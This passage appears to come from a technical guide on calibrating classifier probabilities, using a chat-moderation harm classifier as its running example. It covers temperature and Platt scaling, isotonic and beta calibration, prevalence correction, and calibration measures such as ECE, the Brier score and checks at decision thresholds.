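A temperature T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Raising T above 1 brings them closer together, and as T grows without limit, the probability of each of the K labels approaches 1/K. Lowering T below 1 moves them further apart, and as T approaches 0, the top label's probability approaches 1. Guo and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed and choose the T with the lowest log loss on held-out data.

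The search is easier with β = 1/T. For one message with true label y, the log loss is

−βz_y + ln Σₖ exp(βzₖ)

The first part is a straight line in β, and the second part curves upwards because its second derivative is a variance, which can't be negative. This is the variance of the logits when a label is drawn at random from the tempered probabilities. The loss is therefore convex in β. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss has exactly one minimum whenever the classifier gets at least one message in the calibration set wrong.

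(Plotted against T itself, the loss is generally not convex. Beyond the minimum it climbs towards ln K and flattens out, which a convex curve can't do. It still has only one minimum.)

For each message, the first derivative is the average logit under the tempered probabilities minus the logit of the true label. At the best temperature, these differences sum to zero over the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro give an equivalent condition, which is that the actual log loss equals the log loss expected if the tempered probabilities were correct.

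A fitted T above 1 indicates overconfidence. An overconfident classifier's confident mistakes make its actual loss larger than its raw probabilities imply. The derivative of the loss with respect to β = 1/T is then positive at β = 1, so the loss falls as β decreases, and the fitted T is above 1. An underconfident classifier's actual loss is smaller than its probabilities imply, so the fitted T is below 1.

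Almost any optimiser can find T. One simple method is bisection:

1. Choose a low and a high value of β with the minimum between them.
2. Compute the derivative of the loss halfway between them.
3. If it is positive, the halfway point becomes the new high value. If it is negative, it becomes the new low value.
4. Repeat until the two values almost meet, then set T = 1/β.

In *CalArena* (2026), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues use bisection in their software. Guo and colleagues' original code used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. The example code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also uses L-BFGS, starting from T = 1.5. The choice makes little difference to speed, since Guo and colleagues report that ten iterations of a standard solver are enough.

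Networks are usually trained by minimising log loss, but can still be overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by making its logits bigger, which makes it too confident on new examples. Fitting a single parameter on new examples, again by minimising log loss, corrects this because one parameter has very little room to overfit in the same way. Mattei and Loureiro think the explanation is more complicated, because theoretical work on large models finds that calibration doesn't simply get worse as models grow.

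### A fit by hand

Four messages are enough to show the calculation. The classifier puts the third on the wrong side of 0.5.

| Message | Logit | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 2 | Score at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, harmful | 3 | 0.953 | 0.818 | 0.679 |
| 2, harmful | 1 | 0.731 | 0.622 | 0.562 |
| 3, harmless | 2 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.622 |
| 4, harmless | −2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.378 |
| Sum of logit × score | | 5.11 | 4.00 | 3.09 |
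| Average log loss | | 0.654 | 0.576 | 0.603 |

With two classes, the sum of logit × score over all messages equals the sum of the harmful messages' logits at the optimum, here 3 + 1 = 4. At T = 1, where β = 1/T = 1, the sum is 5.11, so β is too high. At β = 0, every score is 0.5 and the sum is 2, so β is too low. The next bisection step, β = 0.5, gives 4.00, so T = 2.00 to two decimal places.

The losses are consistent with this. If the raw scores were correct, the expected log loss would be 0.376, but the actual loss is 0.654. At T = 2, the expected and actual losses are both 0.576.

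Instead of minimising log loss, one can choose T so that the average confidence in the predicted labels equals the accuracy, a method Mattei and Loureiro discuss. Here the accuracy is 75%, and the average confidence is 86% at T = 1 and 73% at T = 2. Confidence and accuracy match at a T of about 1.76. Four messages are too few for the difference between 1.76 and 2 to be meaningful.

Suppose message 3 had been harmful. Every message would then be on the correct side of 0.5, and the loss would keep falling as T approached 0, so the best fit would turn every score into 0 or 1. This can easily happen when the classifier is good and the calibration set is small. A classifier that is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 50 messages. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the fit slightly, much as Platt smoothed the targets.

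### The missing intercept

With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with A = −1/T and B = 0. No temperature changes a predicted probability of 0.5, so temperature scaling can't correct a classifier that flags too many cases overall.

Suppose every logit is too high by exactly 2. Half of the messages have a raw logit of 2 and a true logit of 0, so 50% of them are harmful. The other half have a raw logit of −2 and a true logit of −4, so 1.8% of them are harmful. Fitting each method to a large calibration set gives:

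| Raw logit | Actual share harmful | Raw score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.881 | 0.741 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 1.8% | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.018 |

Platt scaling recovers the correct slope of 1 and intercept of −2. The smoothed targets make almost no difference in a set this large. Temperature scaling gives T = 1.90, which improves the scores for the upper group but makes those for the lower group much worse. Among 1,000 messages, 259 are harmful, but both the raw and the temperature-scaled scores add up to 500.

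This also makes T harder to interpret. The logits here had exactly the right spread and only their position was wrong, yet the fitted temperature was 1.90, which would normally suggest that they were too spread out. It's worth fitting the intercept as well before concluding that a two-class model is overconfident.

According to Mattei and Loureiro, the statistician David Cox used the one-parameter version in 1958, before it had its current name, to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Cox interpreted a β between 0 and 1 to mean that the "probabilities vary too much".

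When there are many labels, the lack of an intercept helps because temperature scaling never changes which label comes top for a message, so it can't reduce accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. The property is a weaker reason to prefer temperature scaling if a service acts on its own thresholds instead of the top label.

Temperature scaling keeps each message's top label, but it can change the order of messages ranked by probability. Suppose there are three possible labels, and message A has logits of 2 for self-harm and 0 for each of the others, while message B has 1.2 for self-harm and 0 and −8 for the others. At T = 1, the probabilities of self-harm are 0.79 for A and 0.77 for B. At T = 2, they are 0.58 for A and 0.64 for B, so a reviewer working down the ranked list would see B first instead of A.

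### Three alternatives

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score with the smallest squared error, without assuming a particular curve. For example, suppose six messages, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The harmful message in second place breaks the rising pattern, so the algorithm averages its label with those of the next two messages, which are harmless. The calibrated probabilities are then 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1 and 1. The method can correct any distortion that keeps the scores in order. However, it produces ties, and messages with the same calibrated probability all cross a threshold together. It can also return exactly 0 or 1 based on a few examples, and a single mistake at either value makes the log loss infinite. Silva Filho and colleagues note that users often clip the probabilities away from 0 and 1 for this reason.

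Beta calibration starts from the assumption that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1. It has three parameters:

p′ = sigmoid(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c)

When a = b, this is Platt scaling on the logit. When they differ, the function can adjust the two ends of the scale differently, because a has the most effect near 0 and b near 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a score of 0.01 stays at 0.01 but a score of 0.99 falls to 0.91. That would suit a classifier that is overconfident only at high scores.

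Vector scaling extends Platt scaling to many labels. It gives each label its own slope and intercept and applies the softmax to aₖzₖ + bₖ. Unlike temperature scaling, it can correct a model that overestimates harassment and underestimates self-harm. With 14 labels, it has 28 parameters. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit affect every label, has 210 and is much easier to overfit.

### Held-out or cross-validated scores

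For a large guard model, holding back some labelled messages is usually the most practical way to keep the calibration set separate from the training data. Guo and colleagues note that the validation set used to tune the model's settings can also serve as the calibration set.

When labels are scarce and the classifier is quick to train, cross-validation makes better use of the labels. Platt divided the training data into three parts, trained on two and scored the third, and repeated this until every example had a score from a model not trained on it. scikit-learn can then either keep the classifier and calibration map from each round and average their probabilities, or pool the held-out scores, fit one map to them, and apply it to a final classifier trained on all the data. The second option takes less compute to run, but its map does not match the final classifier perfectly, because it was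 fitted to scores from classifiers trained on less data.

When harmful messages are rare, a random split can leave some parts without any. If five harmful messages fall at random into five equal parts, there is about a 96% chance that at least one part gets none. Platt scaling fitted on 980 harmless messages and no harmful ones would return 1/982 for every score. Dividing the harmful and harmless messages separately avoids this problem as long as there are at least as many harmful messages as parts.

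### How few positives are enough

scikit-learn recommends the sigmoid for small samples and says that isotonic regression does at least as well once there are more than about 1,000. When harm is rare, the total can be deceptive. A thousand messages with 20 harmful ones among them provide only 20 examples from which to draw the top of the curve.

A rough calculation shows how precisely B can be estimated with 20 harmful messages among 1,000. In Lin and colleagues' formulas, the curvature of the loss with respect to B is Σ p(1 − p), and the standard error of B is roughly one over its square root. If all 1,000 messages have a probability of 0.02, the standard error is 0.23, so the 95% interval for the odds extends by a factor of 1.56 in each direction. A message given a probability of exactly 0.05, the service's review threshold, might have a true risk anywhere from about 3.3% to 7.6%. With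 200 harmful messages in 10,000, the factor falls to 1.15.

This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the slope is known. The interval is also wider for a classifier that separates the classes well, because fewer messages have middling probabilities and the sum is therefore smaller. A few dozen harmful messages are probably enough to correct gross over-flagging, but not to place a threshold precisely. Fitting a temperature takes less data than fitting a slope and an intercept, but that doesn't help if the error is in the intercept.

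### One map or several

A classifier that scores each kind of harm separately needs a Platt map for each score. Berta and colleagues describe a similar method for mutually exclusive labels that calibrates each label against all the others and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A moderation service whose categories can overlap should skip the rescaling, because it would cut probabilities of 0.8 for fraud and 0.7 for threats to 0.53 and 0.47.

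Groups of users may also need their own maps. A classifier's probabilities can be too high for one language and too low for another, and a single map would average the two errors. But splitting the calibration set by group leaves fewer harmful messages in each, and six are too few to fit both a slope and an intercept. One compromise is to share the slope across groups and fit a separate intercept for each, which takes 15 parameters for 14 groups instead of 28. This is consistent with the normal-distribution model above, in which a difference in prevalence changes only the intercept.

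### Logits or probabilities

Many services return only probabilities rather than logits. Temperature scaling gives the same result with either, because the softmax of log-probabilities divided by T equals the softmax of logits divided by T, as Mattei and Loureiro show. With two classes, logit(p) recovers the original logit.

Platt scaling can damage scores that were already correct if it is applied to the probability itself, as sigmoid(αp + β), which some software does. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and the map reproduces 0.1 and 0.9 exactly. Then α = 5.49 and β = −2.75, and the map changes a score of 0.01 to 0.063. The chat service would start reviewing messages that it should allow. Platt scaling on logits doesn't have this problem, since a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every score unchanged.

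Platt scaling can correct overconfidence when its inputs are logits, because any slope below 1 pulls the probabilities towards the centre. When its inputs are probabilities, the curve pushes them away from the centre and can't repair overconfidence. Silva Filho and colleagues list this as a drawback of Platt scaling because they tested it on probabilities. They recommend applying a conversion such as the logit to probabilities first.

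Probabilities rounded to 0 are also a problem, because a score of exactly 0 has a logit of minus infinity. The software has to substitute a small number, and the choice can affect the fit. Replacing 0 with 0.005 gives a logit of −5.3, while replacing it with 0.000001 gives −13.8. If one of those messages turns out to be harmful, the second choice produces a much larger loss, and the fit will flatten the slope for all the other messages to reduce it. For scores rounded to two decimals, 0.005 is the more natural substitute, because anything below it would have been rounded to 0.

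### Correcting for extra positives

Teams often add harmful messages to a calibration set on purpose, because a random sample would contain so few. The resulting probabilities are right for the calibration set and too high for real traffic, but there is a simple correction. Write π for the prevalence in the calibration set. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message with score s is harmful are

odds = π / (1 − π) × P(s | harmful) / P(s | harmless)

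Adding harmful messages changes the first factor. It leaves the second alone, provided that the harmful messages in the set look like harmful messages in traffic and the same goes for the harmless ones. If the prevalence in traffic is π′, the corrected probability p′ therefore satisfies

logit(p′) = logit(p) + logit(π′) − logit(π)

If half of the calibration set is harmful but only 1% of traffic is, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 1 in the calibration set and 1 to 99 in traffic. This is why we divided the odds by 99 in the earlier example, which turned 0.9 into 0.083. The same calculation turns 0.99 into 0.5 and 0.999 into 0.91.

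The correction subtracts ln 99 = 4.60 from every message's logit, which in Platt's notation means adding 4.60 to B. The service could instead leave the probabilities alone and move its thresholds from 0.05 and 0.90 to 0.84 and 0.9989. Silva Filho and colleagues give a threshold rule for the simpler case where both errors are equally bad. For this change in prevalence, their rule gives a threshold of 0.99, which agrees with the formula.

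A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages often has the same problem before calibration. If its logits are right for the training data, they are all 4.60 too high for traffic in which 1% of messages are harmful. Platt scaling fitted on a random sample of that traffic would correct this through its intercept, which temperature scaling lacks. A team that prefers temperature scaling can fit T on the balanced data and then subtract 4.60 from the scaled logits.

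The correction is accurate only if the estimate of π′ is. If the true prevalence is 0.5% rather than 1%, the 0.9 should become 0.043, not 0.083, which moves it from above the review threshold to below it. Estimating prevalence requires a random sample, and the sample must be large when the event is rare. Finding 10 harmful messages among 1,000 is compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

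The assumption that the classes look the same fails when the team picks messages for labelling by their scores. Suppose the service receives 100,000 messages, and the team labels all 1,000 that score above 0.5 and a random 990 of the other 99,000. It finds 400 harmful messages in the first group and 3 in the second, so the labelled set is 20% harmful. Each of the 3 stands for 100 messages, so the traffic contains about 700 harmful ones, or 0.7%. Applying the formula with 20% and 0.7% would cut the probability for the high-scoring group from 40% to 1.8%, even though 40% was already correct because the team labelled every message in that group. Weighting each message in the fit by the number of messages it represents, which is 1 above 0.5 and 100 below, fixes this. However, the result then depends heavily on a few labels. With 6 harmful messages in the low-scoring sample instead of 3, the estimated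 prevalence would be 1%.

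## How calibration is measured

Every measure of calibration pools messages and compares the predictions with the labels. The measures differ in which messages they pool and how they add up the errors, so two of them can easily give conflicting results for the same classifier.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces it to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. The chat service could draw one like this:

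1. Score a set of labelled test messages and sort them into bins by score.
2. In each bin, compute the average score and the share of messages that are harmful.
3. Plot one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the harmful share on the vertical axis.
4. Add the diagonal, where the two are equal, and a histogram of the scores.

Suppose the service does this with 1,000 messages and three bins:

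| Scores | Messages | Mean prediction | Harmful | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.05 | 800 | 0.02 | 24 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | 150 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.20 |
| above 0.60 | 50 | 0.90 | 35 | 0.70 |

The first point lies slightly above the diagonal, because harm is more common than predicted, and the other two lie below it. The third looks worst, but it represents only 50 messages, and the 95% interval for its observed frequency is 56% to 81%. The interval for the first bin is 2.0% to 4.4%, and the prediction falls just outside it.

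The shape of the curve gives a clue to the fault. This table shows the share of harmful messages at three scores for three kinds of miscalibrated classifier:

| Fault | Score 0.1 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: logits twice the right size | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Underconfident: logits half the right size | 1.2% | 50% | 98.8% |
| Constant shift: logits too high by 1 | 3.9% | 27% | 77% |

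On a reliability diagram, overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal, and underconfidence makes it steeper in the middle. A constant shift in the logits puts the whole curve on one side of the diagonal, with the largest gap near the middle. Liu and colleagues used these diagrams to assess guard models and found that WildGuard, three versions of Llama Guard and two HarmBench classifiers tended to be overconfident, while Aegis-Guard and MD-Judge did not.

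Many papers on neural networks use the same name for a plot of confidence calibration, which covers only the top label. With two labels, this plot combines the two ends of the scale, since scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as 90% confidence. Combining them can hide a constant shift. In the last row of the table, the top label is right 96% of the time at a score of 0.1 and 77% of the time at 0.9. If the two groups are equally large, the plot shows 86% accuracy at 90% confidence, which looks like mild overconfidence.

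### Expected calibration error

ECE condenses the diagram into one number. With N messages in total and nₖ in bin k,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |observed frequencyₖ − mean predictionₖ|

For the three bins above, this is

0.80 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.033

An average error of 3.3 percentage points sounds good. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875 for their own guard model and 0.1384 for a competitor, Qwen3Guard, on other data.

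However, the lowest bin contains every message that the service allows without review. The scores predicted 16 harmful messages in this bin, but there were 24. Each counts as a loss of 20, so the total loss is 480 instead of 320. If the true risk is 1.5 times the score throughout the bin, every message scored between 0.033 and 0.05 should be reviewed. Yet the bin contributes only 0.008 to the ECE, about a quarter of the total.

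The bin may also hide larger errors. Suppose 400 of the 800 messages have a mean prediction of 0.01 and include 2 harmful ones, and the other 400 have a mean of 0.03 and include 22. The totals are the same as before, but splitting the bin raises the ECE to 0.037. It also shows that half of the allowed messages have a 5.5% risk of being harmful, which is above the review threshold.

### Bins and small samples

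*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) describes 15 equal-width bins as the most popular choice. There is no strong reason to use that number, and other choices give different results. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), reliability diagrams for 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. In *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026), varying the number of equal-width bins between 5 and 50 changed the ECE by up to 0.02 on synthetic data.

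A tiny change in the scores can change the ECE just as much. Classifier B from earlier is useless because it gives every message a score of 0.2. Its ECE is 0 because 20% of the messages are harmful and ECE does not measure ranking. Suppose the scores were instead 0.199 for harmful messages and 0.201 for harmless ones. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.2 would separate the two groups and the ECE would jump to 0.32. With four, both groups would fall in the same bin and the ECE would be 0.0006.

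ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Even if a classifier is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies will differ from the predictions by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up instead of cancelling out. If a bin has no true error and its observed frequency has a standard error of σ, the expected gap is about 0.8σ. With the bins and predictions in the running example, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an average ECE of about 0.009 on 1,000 messages and 0.03 on 100. The service's ECE of 0.033 is therefore good evidence of miscalibration with 1,000 messages, but would be almost no evidence with 100.

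Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, demonstrated this bias on a model that predicts deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. They measured the average absolute gap along a smoothed calibration curve, which is close to an ECE without bins. This gap averaged 13.0 per thousand in samples of 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand in samples of 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have averaged about 12.0 per thousand in the samples of 500.

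The bias can lead to a poor choice of calibration method. Roelofs and colleagues used each error measure to choose among three calibration methods for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE matched their best estimate of the correct choice for only three of the ten, and an improved version matched it for seven. The best estimate came from curves fitted to the data, so it may be wrong in places too. In their simulations, detecting a 2% calibration error took more than 10,000 examples even with the improved version.

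### Better estimates of the error

Roelofs and colleagues' improved version uses equal-mass bins, each with the same number of messages, and takes the largest number of bins for which the observed frequencies keep rising with the score. In all their comparisons, equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins. Equal-mass bins suit the chat service's lower threshold, because eight of ten bins would cover scores below 0.05. But the top bin would combine the 50 messages that score around 0.90 with 50 that score around 0.30. A service with two thresholds may do better to set the bin boundaries around those thresholds by hand.

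Bootstrap intervals give an idea of the uncertainty in the ECE. The service draws 1,000 messages from its test set with replacement, recalculates the ECE, repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Sadatsafavi and colleagues point out that each recalculated ECE has the upward bias too, which shifts the interval up. The interval never includes zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

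To test whether a classifier is miscalibrated at all, it makes more sense to assume that its scores are correct, generate artificial labels from them, and see how large an ECE arises by chance. In the running example, that ECE would rarely exceed 0.02. Dimitriadis and colleagues use the same kind of simulation to draw consistency bands around the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

Other methods correct the estimate. Sadatsafavi and colleagues' most effective correction shrinks the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus sampling noise would produce the observed average. For the heart attack model, it cut the estimate at 500 patients from 13.0 to 6.7 per thousand, much closer to the 4.4 from the large samples. *V-ECE* (2026) instead uses cross-validation so that a flexible curve cannot inflate the error by fitting noise in the messages used to evaluate it.

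Smooth ECE measures calibration without bins. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023) take the difference between label and score for every message and average these differences over messages with similar scores, giving closer scores more weight. The measure is the average size of the smoothed differences. The method sets the smoothing width automatically. According to Lane, it chooses the width that equals the resulting smooth ECE. Lane also warns that another measure with the same name uses a fixed width of 0.01.

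The automatically chosen smoothing width is a drawback for a service with a low decision threshold. If the smooth ECE were about 0.03, the smoothing would blend messages scored 0.02 with those scored 0.05, which the service treats differently.

Dimitriadis and colleagues instead fit a monotone reliability curve by isotonic regression, which can also serve as a calibration map. The flat stretches of the curve act as bins, and the data determine where they start and end. In their simulations, this estimated the true frequencies more accurately than every binning scheme they tried. But if harm is actually less common at a predicted probability of 0.6 than at 0.5, the monotone curve will average the two and hide the difference.

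### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical statisticians often summarise miscalibration with two numbers, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. They fit a logistic regression to the test data:

logit(observed risk) = intercept + slope × logit(predicted risk)

A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate. A negative intercept means the model overestimates probabilities.

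This is the same equation as Platt scaling on the logit, with slope −A and intercept −B in Platt's notation. Platt scaling uses the fitted numbers to change the scores, while the medical version uses them to describe the miscalibration.

If each message in the running example is scored at its bin's mean prediction, the slope is 0.71 and the intercept is −0.75. The fitted curve crosses the diagonal at a score of about 0.07, so the classifier underestimates risk below that point and overestimates it above. The mean prediction over all 1,000 messages is 10.6%, compared with an observed rate of 8.9%, so a service that checked only the average would see that the classifier overestimates risk overall but miss that it underestimates risk for the messages the service allows.

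The intercept has two versions. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (2026) defines the intercept and slope jointly, as above. The jointly fitted intercept describes the error at a score of 0.5, where there may be few messages. To measure overall over- or underestimation, statisticians fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which here gives −0.36.

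Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, discuss a coronary artery disease model developed on patients from 18 centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04, so the model overestimated risk, and the slope was 0.63, so its predictions were too extreme. Comparing the prevalences alone would have suggested that the model underestimated risk, because the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than in the development data (31%).

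Estimating the calibration intercept and slope takes less data than estimating a whole calibration curve. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve, and consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope in smaller samples. But the intercept can be near 0 and the slope near 1 even when parts of the curve are far from the diagonal.

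The calibration intercept and slope are especially limited as checks after Platt scaling. On the data used to fit the map, the calibrated scores have an intercept of almost exactly 0 and a slope of almost exactly 1 by construction. Even on new test data, the intercept and slope measure only the kind of error that Platt scaling can correct, while a reliability diagram can show other kinds.

### Splitting the Brier score

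If all messages in a bin have the same score, the Brier score divides exactly into calibration loss and refinement loss:

calibration loss = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (observed frequencyₖ − predictionₖ)²

refinement loss = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × observed frequencyₖ × (1 − observed frequencyₖ)

In the running example, the calibration loss is 0.0036 and the refinement loss is 0.0578, which add up to a Brier score of 0.0614. Perfect calibration would lower the Brier score by only 6%, because most of the penalty comes from harmful and harmless messages to which the classifier gives the same score.

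Squaring makes the small gap in the lowest bin almost disappear. That bin accounts for only 2% of the calibration loss, although it contains all the harmful messages that the service allowed. The corresponding share for log loss is 13%. A team mainly concerned about missed harm has some reason to prefer log loss, provided that no score is exactly 0 or 1.

With continuous scores, the simple split is no longer exact. Dimitriadis and colleagues restore it by using their monotone curve as the calibrated forecast. Calibration loss is then the amount by which the Brier score falls when the curve's values replace the original scores. They applied this to the Niamey rain forecasts:

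| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration loss | Brier score after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-centre ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.200 |
| Historical frequencies | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.212 |
| Adjusted ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.214 |
| Logistic regression | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

Always forecasting the overall frequency of rain would have scored 0.244, which is better than the ensemble from the European weather centre scored. The ensemble came second after calibration, so a calibration map could correct most of its disadvantage. The calibrated scores are somewhat better than they should be because the monotone curve was fitted to the same 86 forecasts it is scored on.

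### Why CalArena uses a proper score

CalArena, a benchmark by Berta and colleagues, compares calibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. It ranks them by post-hoc improvement, which is the Brier score before calibration minus the Brier score after it, on the same test data.

A calibration map can merge messages with different scores, but it can't separate messages that have the same score, so it can't reduce the true refinement loss. If the expected Brier score falls, the calibration loss must therefore have fallen by at least as much. If the map makes the predictions less informative, the refinement loss rises, and the expected Brier score includes that increase.

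ECE can fall to 0 even when the Brier score gets worse. In the running example, a map that gives every message a score of 0.089 reduces the ECE from 0.033 to 0 but raises the Brier score from 0.0614 to 0.0811, a post-hoc improvement of −0.020. A map that moved each bin to its observed frequency would also have an ECE of 0, but its post-hoc improvement would be +0.0036.

In CalArena, binning methods ranked well on ECE while making the Brier score worse. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) addresses this problem by plotting calibration together with sharpness, which helps show when a method has discarded information.

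Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score over log loss because log loss can be infinite. Post-hoc improvement is a good way to choose between recalibration maps for one classifier, but it doesn't measure how much miscalibration remains. A badly calibrated classifier can improve a lot and still be unsafe to use with cost-based thresholds.

### Checking the thresholds

Calibration is most important to check near scores of 0.05 and 0.90, where the service's action changes. Suppose the service labels 500 messages with scores close to 0.05 and finds that 40 are harmful. That is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%, so the service should be reviewing some of the messages that score just below 0.05. It can repeat the check at lower scores until it finds where about 5% of messages are harmful.

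The messages used to check a threshold must have scores close to it, not merely above it. Even if 97% of all messages scored above 0.90 are harmful, the share could be only 80% for those between 0.90 and 0.92. The service should then send that group to a reviewer instead of blocking it. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a classifier optimised for one threshold may be "wildly unreliable" at other scores.

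Calibration errors at a decision threshold can have large consequences even when two models rank cases almost equally well. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.771) and NICE Framingham (AUROC 0.776). At a 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

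*Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) proposes Cutoff Calibration Error for services that don't know their thresholds in advance. The calculation adds up the signed differences between labels and scores within every possible range of scores, then divides each sum by the total number of messages. The error is the largest result, ignoring its sign. In the running example, the largest error that the three bins can show is for scores above 0.05, where the classifier predicted 90 harmful messages and there were 65. The error is 25/1,000, or 0.025.

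A small Cutoff Calibration Error provably limits how much a decision-maker could gain from any order-preserving correction of the scores. When the costs of the two mistakes add up to 1, the limit is twice the error. For a service that can only allow or block, with costs of 20 and 10, the limit here is 1.5 per message. Allowing everything would cost only 1.78 per message, so the guarantee has little practical value at this level of error. It would be more useful for a classifier that was already very well calibrated.

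Rossellini and colleagues also show that measures based on the distance to the nearest calibrated classifier offer no such protection, and smooth ECE tracks that distance. For example, the altered version of classifier B would be calibrated if every score moved by only 0.001, but with a threshold of 0.2, it would block every harmless message and allow every harmful one. The case is artificial, because the scores rank the messages in exactly the wrong order, but it shows that a low smooth ECE cannot replace a check at the threshold.

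### Classes, groups and hidden errors

A classifier with 14 harm categories needs a separate calibration check for each. If the ECE is 0.01 for 13 categories and 0.15 for self-harm, the average is 0.02, and a team that reported only the average would miss the problem. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* found similar masking in its synthetic data, where averaging over classes gave a noticeably lower error than the other estimates.

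Opposite errors for different groups of users can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose 1,000 messages have a score of 0.05, 900 in English and 100 in Bangla. If 27 of the English messages and 23 of the Bangla ones are harmful, the overall frequency is 5%, which matches the score, but the risk is 3% for English and 23% for Bangla.

Comparing the ECE between groups of different sizes is risky. Even if both groups were perfectly calibrated, with scores distributed as in the running example, the average ECE would be about 0.003 for 10,000 messages and 0.03 for 100. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that this effect of sample size can distort judgments of fairness, since under-represented groups usually have the smallest samples. Comparing observed and predicted frequencies, with intervals, is safer and also shows the direction of the error.

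These checks work only for groups that someone has thought to label. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a method that looks for groups automatically. It learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the differences between labels and scores in each neighbourhood. It penalises neighbourhoods that are too small, because it could otherwise isolate single examples and treat noise as calibration error.

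Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on 10,000 artificial examples in three clusters. The correct logits were 1 lower than the classifier's in one cluster, the same in another and 1 higher in the third. At a score of 0.5, the true frequencies are therefore 27%, 50% and 73%, which average 50% if the clusters are equally common. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect, but the method recovered the hidden errors with a correlation of 0.95. They then applied the method to twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that calibration often varied with the type of input, though some combinations of model and benchmark had a mostly uniform bias.

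### What each measure can establish

None of these measures can prove that a classifier is calibrated, because a small sample may be too noisy to reveal an error and a large one may still contain groups whose errors cancel. For the chat service, the frequencies near 0.05 and 0.90 should come first, since they bear directly on what it does with a message. The other measures answer different questions:

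| Measure | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability diagram with intervals | Where scores are too high or too low | Whether errors cancel within a bin |
| ECE, compared with its value under chance | That some miscalibration exists | Its direction, or whether the classifier is useful |
| Intercept and slope | General overestimation or overconfidence, from fairly few labels | That the curve follows the diagonal throughout |
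| Post-hoc improvement | Which map helps a given classifier most | How much miscalibration remains |
| Frequency near a threshold | Whether that threshold fits the costs | Whether other scores are reliable |
| Checks by class and group | Which of the known groups has a problem | Whether unlabelled groups have one |

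## Experiments comparing calibration methods

*Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared ten kinds of classifier on eight two-class problems. Boosted trees and support vector machines were underconfident, with scores bunched towards the middle, and Platt scaling corrected them well. Naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Neural networks hardly needed calibrating. Isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling on small calibration sets but at least as well on sets of about 1,000 cases or more, the same figure that scikit-learn's guide gives today.

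By 2017, neural networks needed calibrating. Guo and colleagues tested several, including one with 110 layers that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. Temperature scaling cut that network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%. It didn't help on a set of Reuters news stories, where the error was already below 1%. Matrix scaling, which has far more parameters, did badly on datasets with hundreds of classes.

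Both studies froze each classifier and changed only the calibration map. Later experiments mostly kept that design but added more data, more calibration methods and, eventually, guard models.

### CalArena

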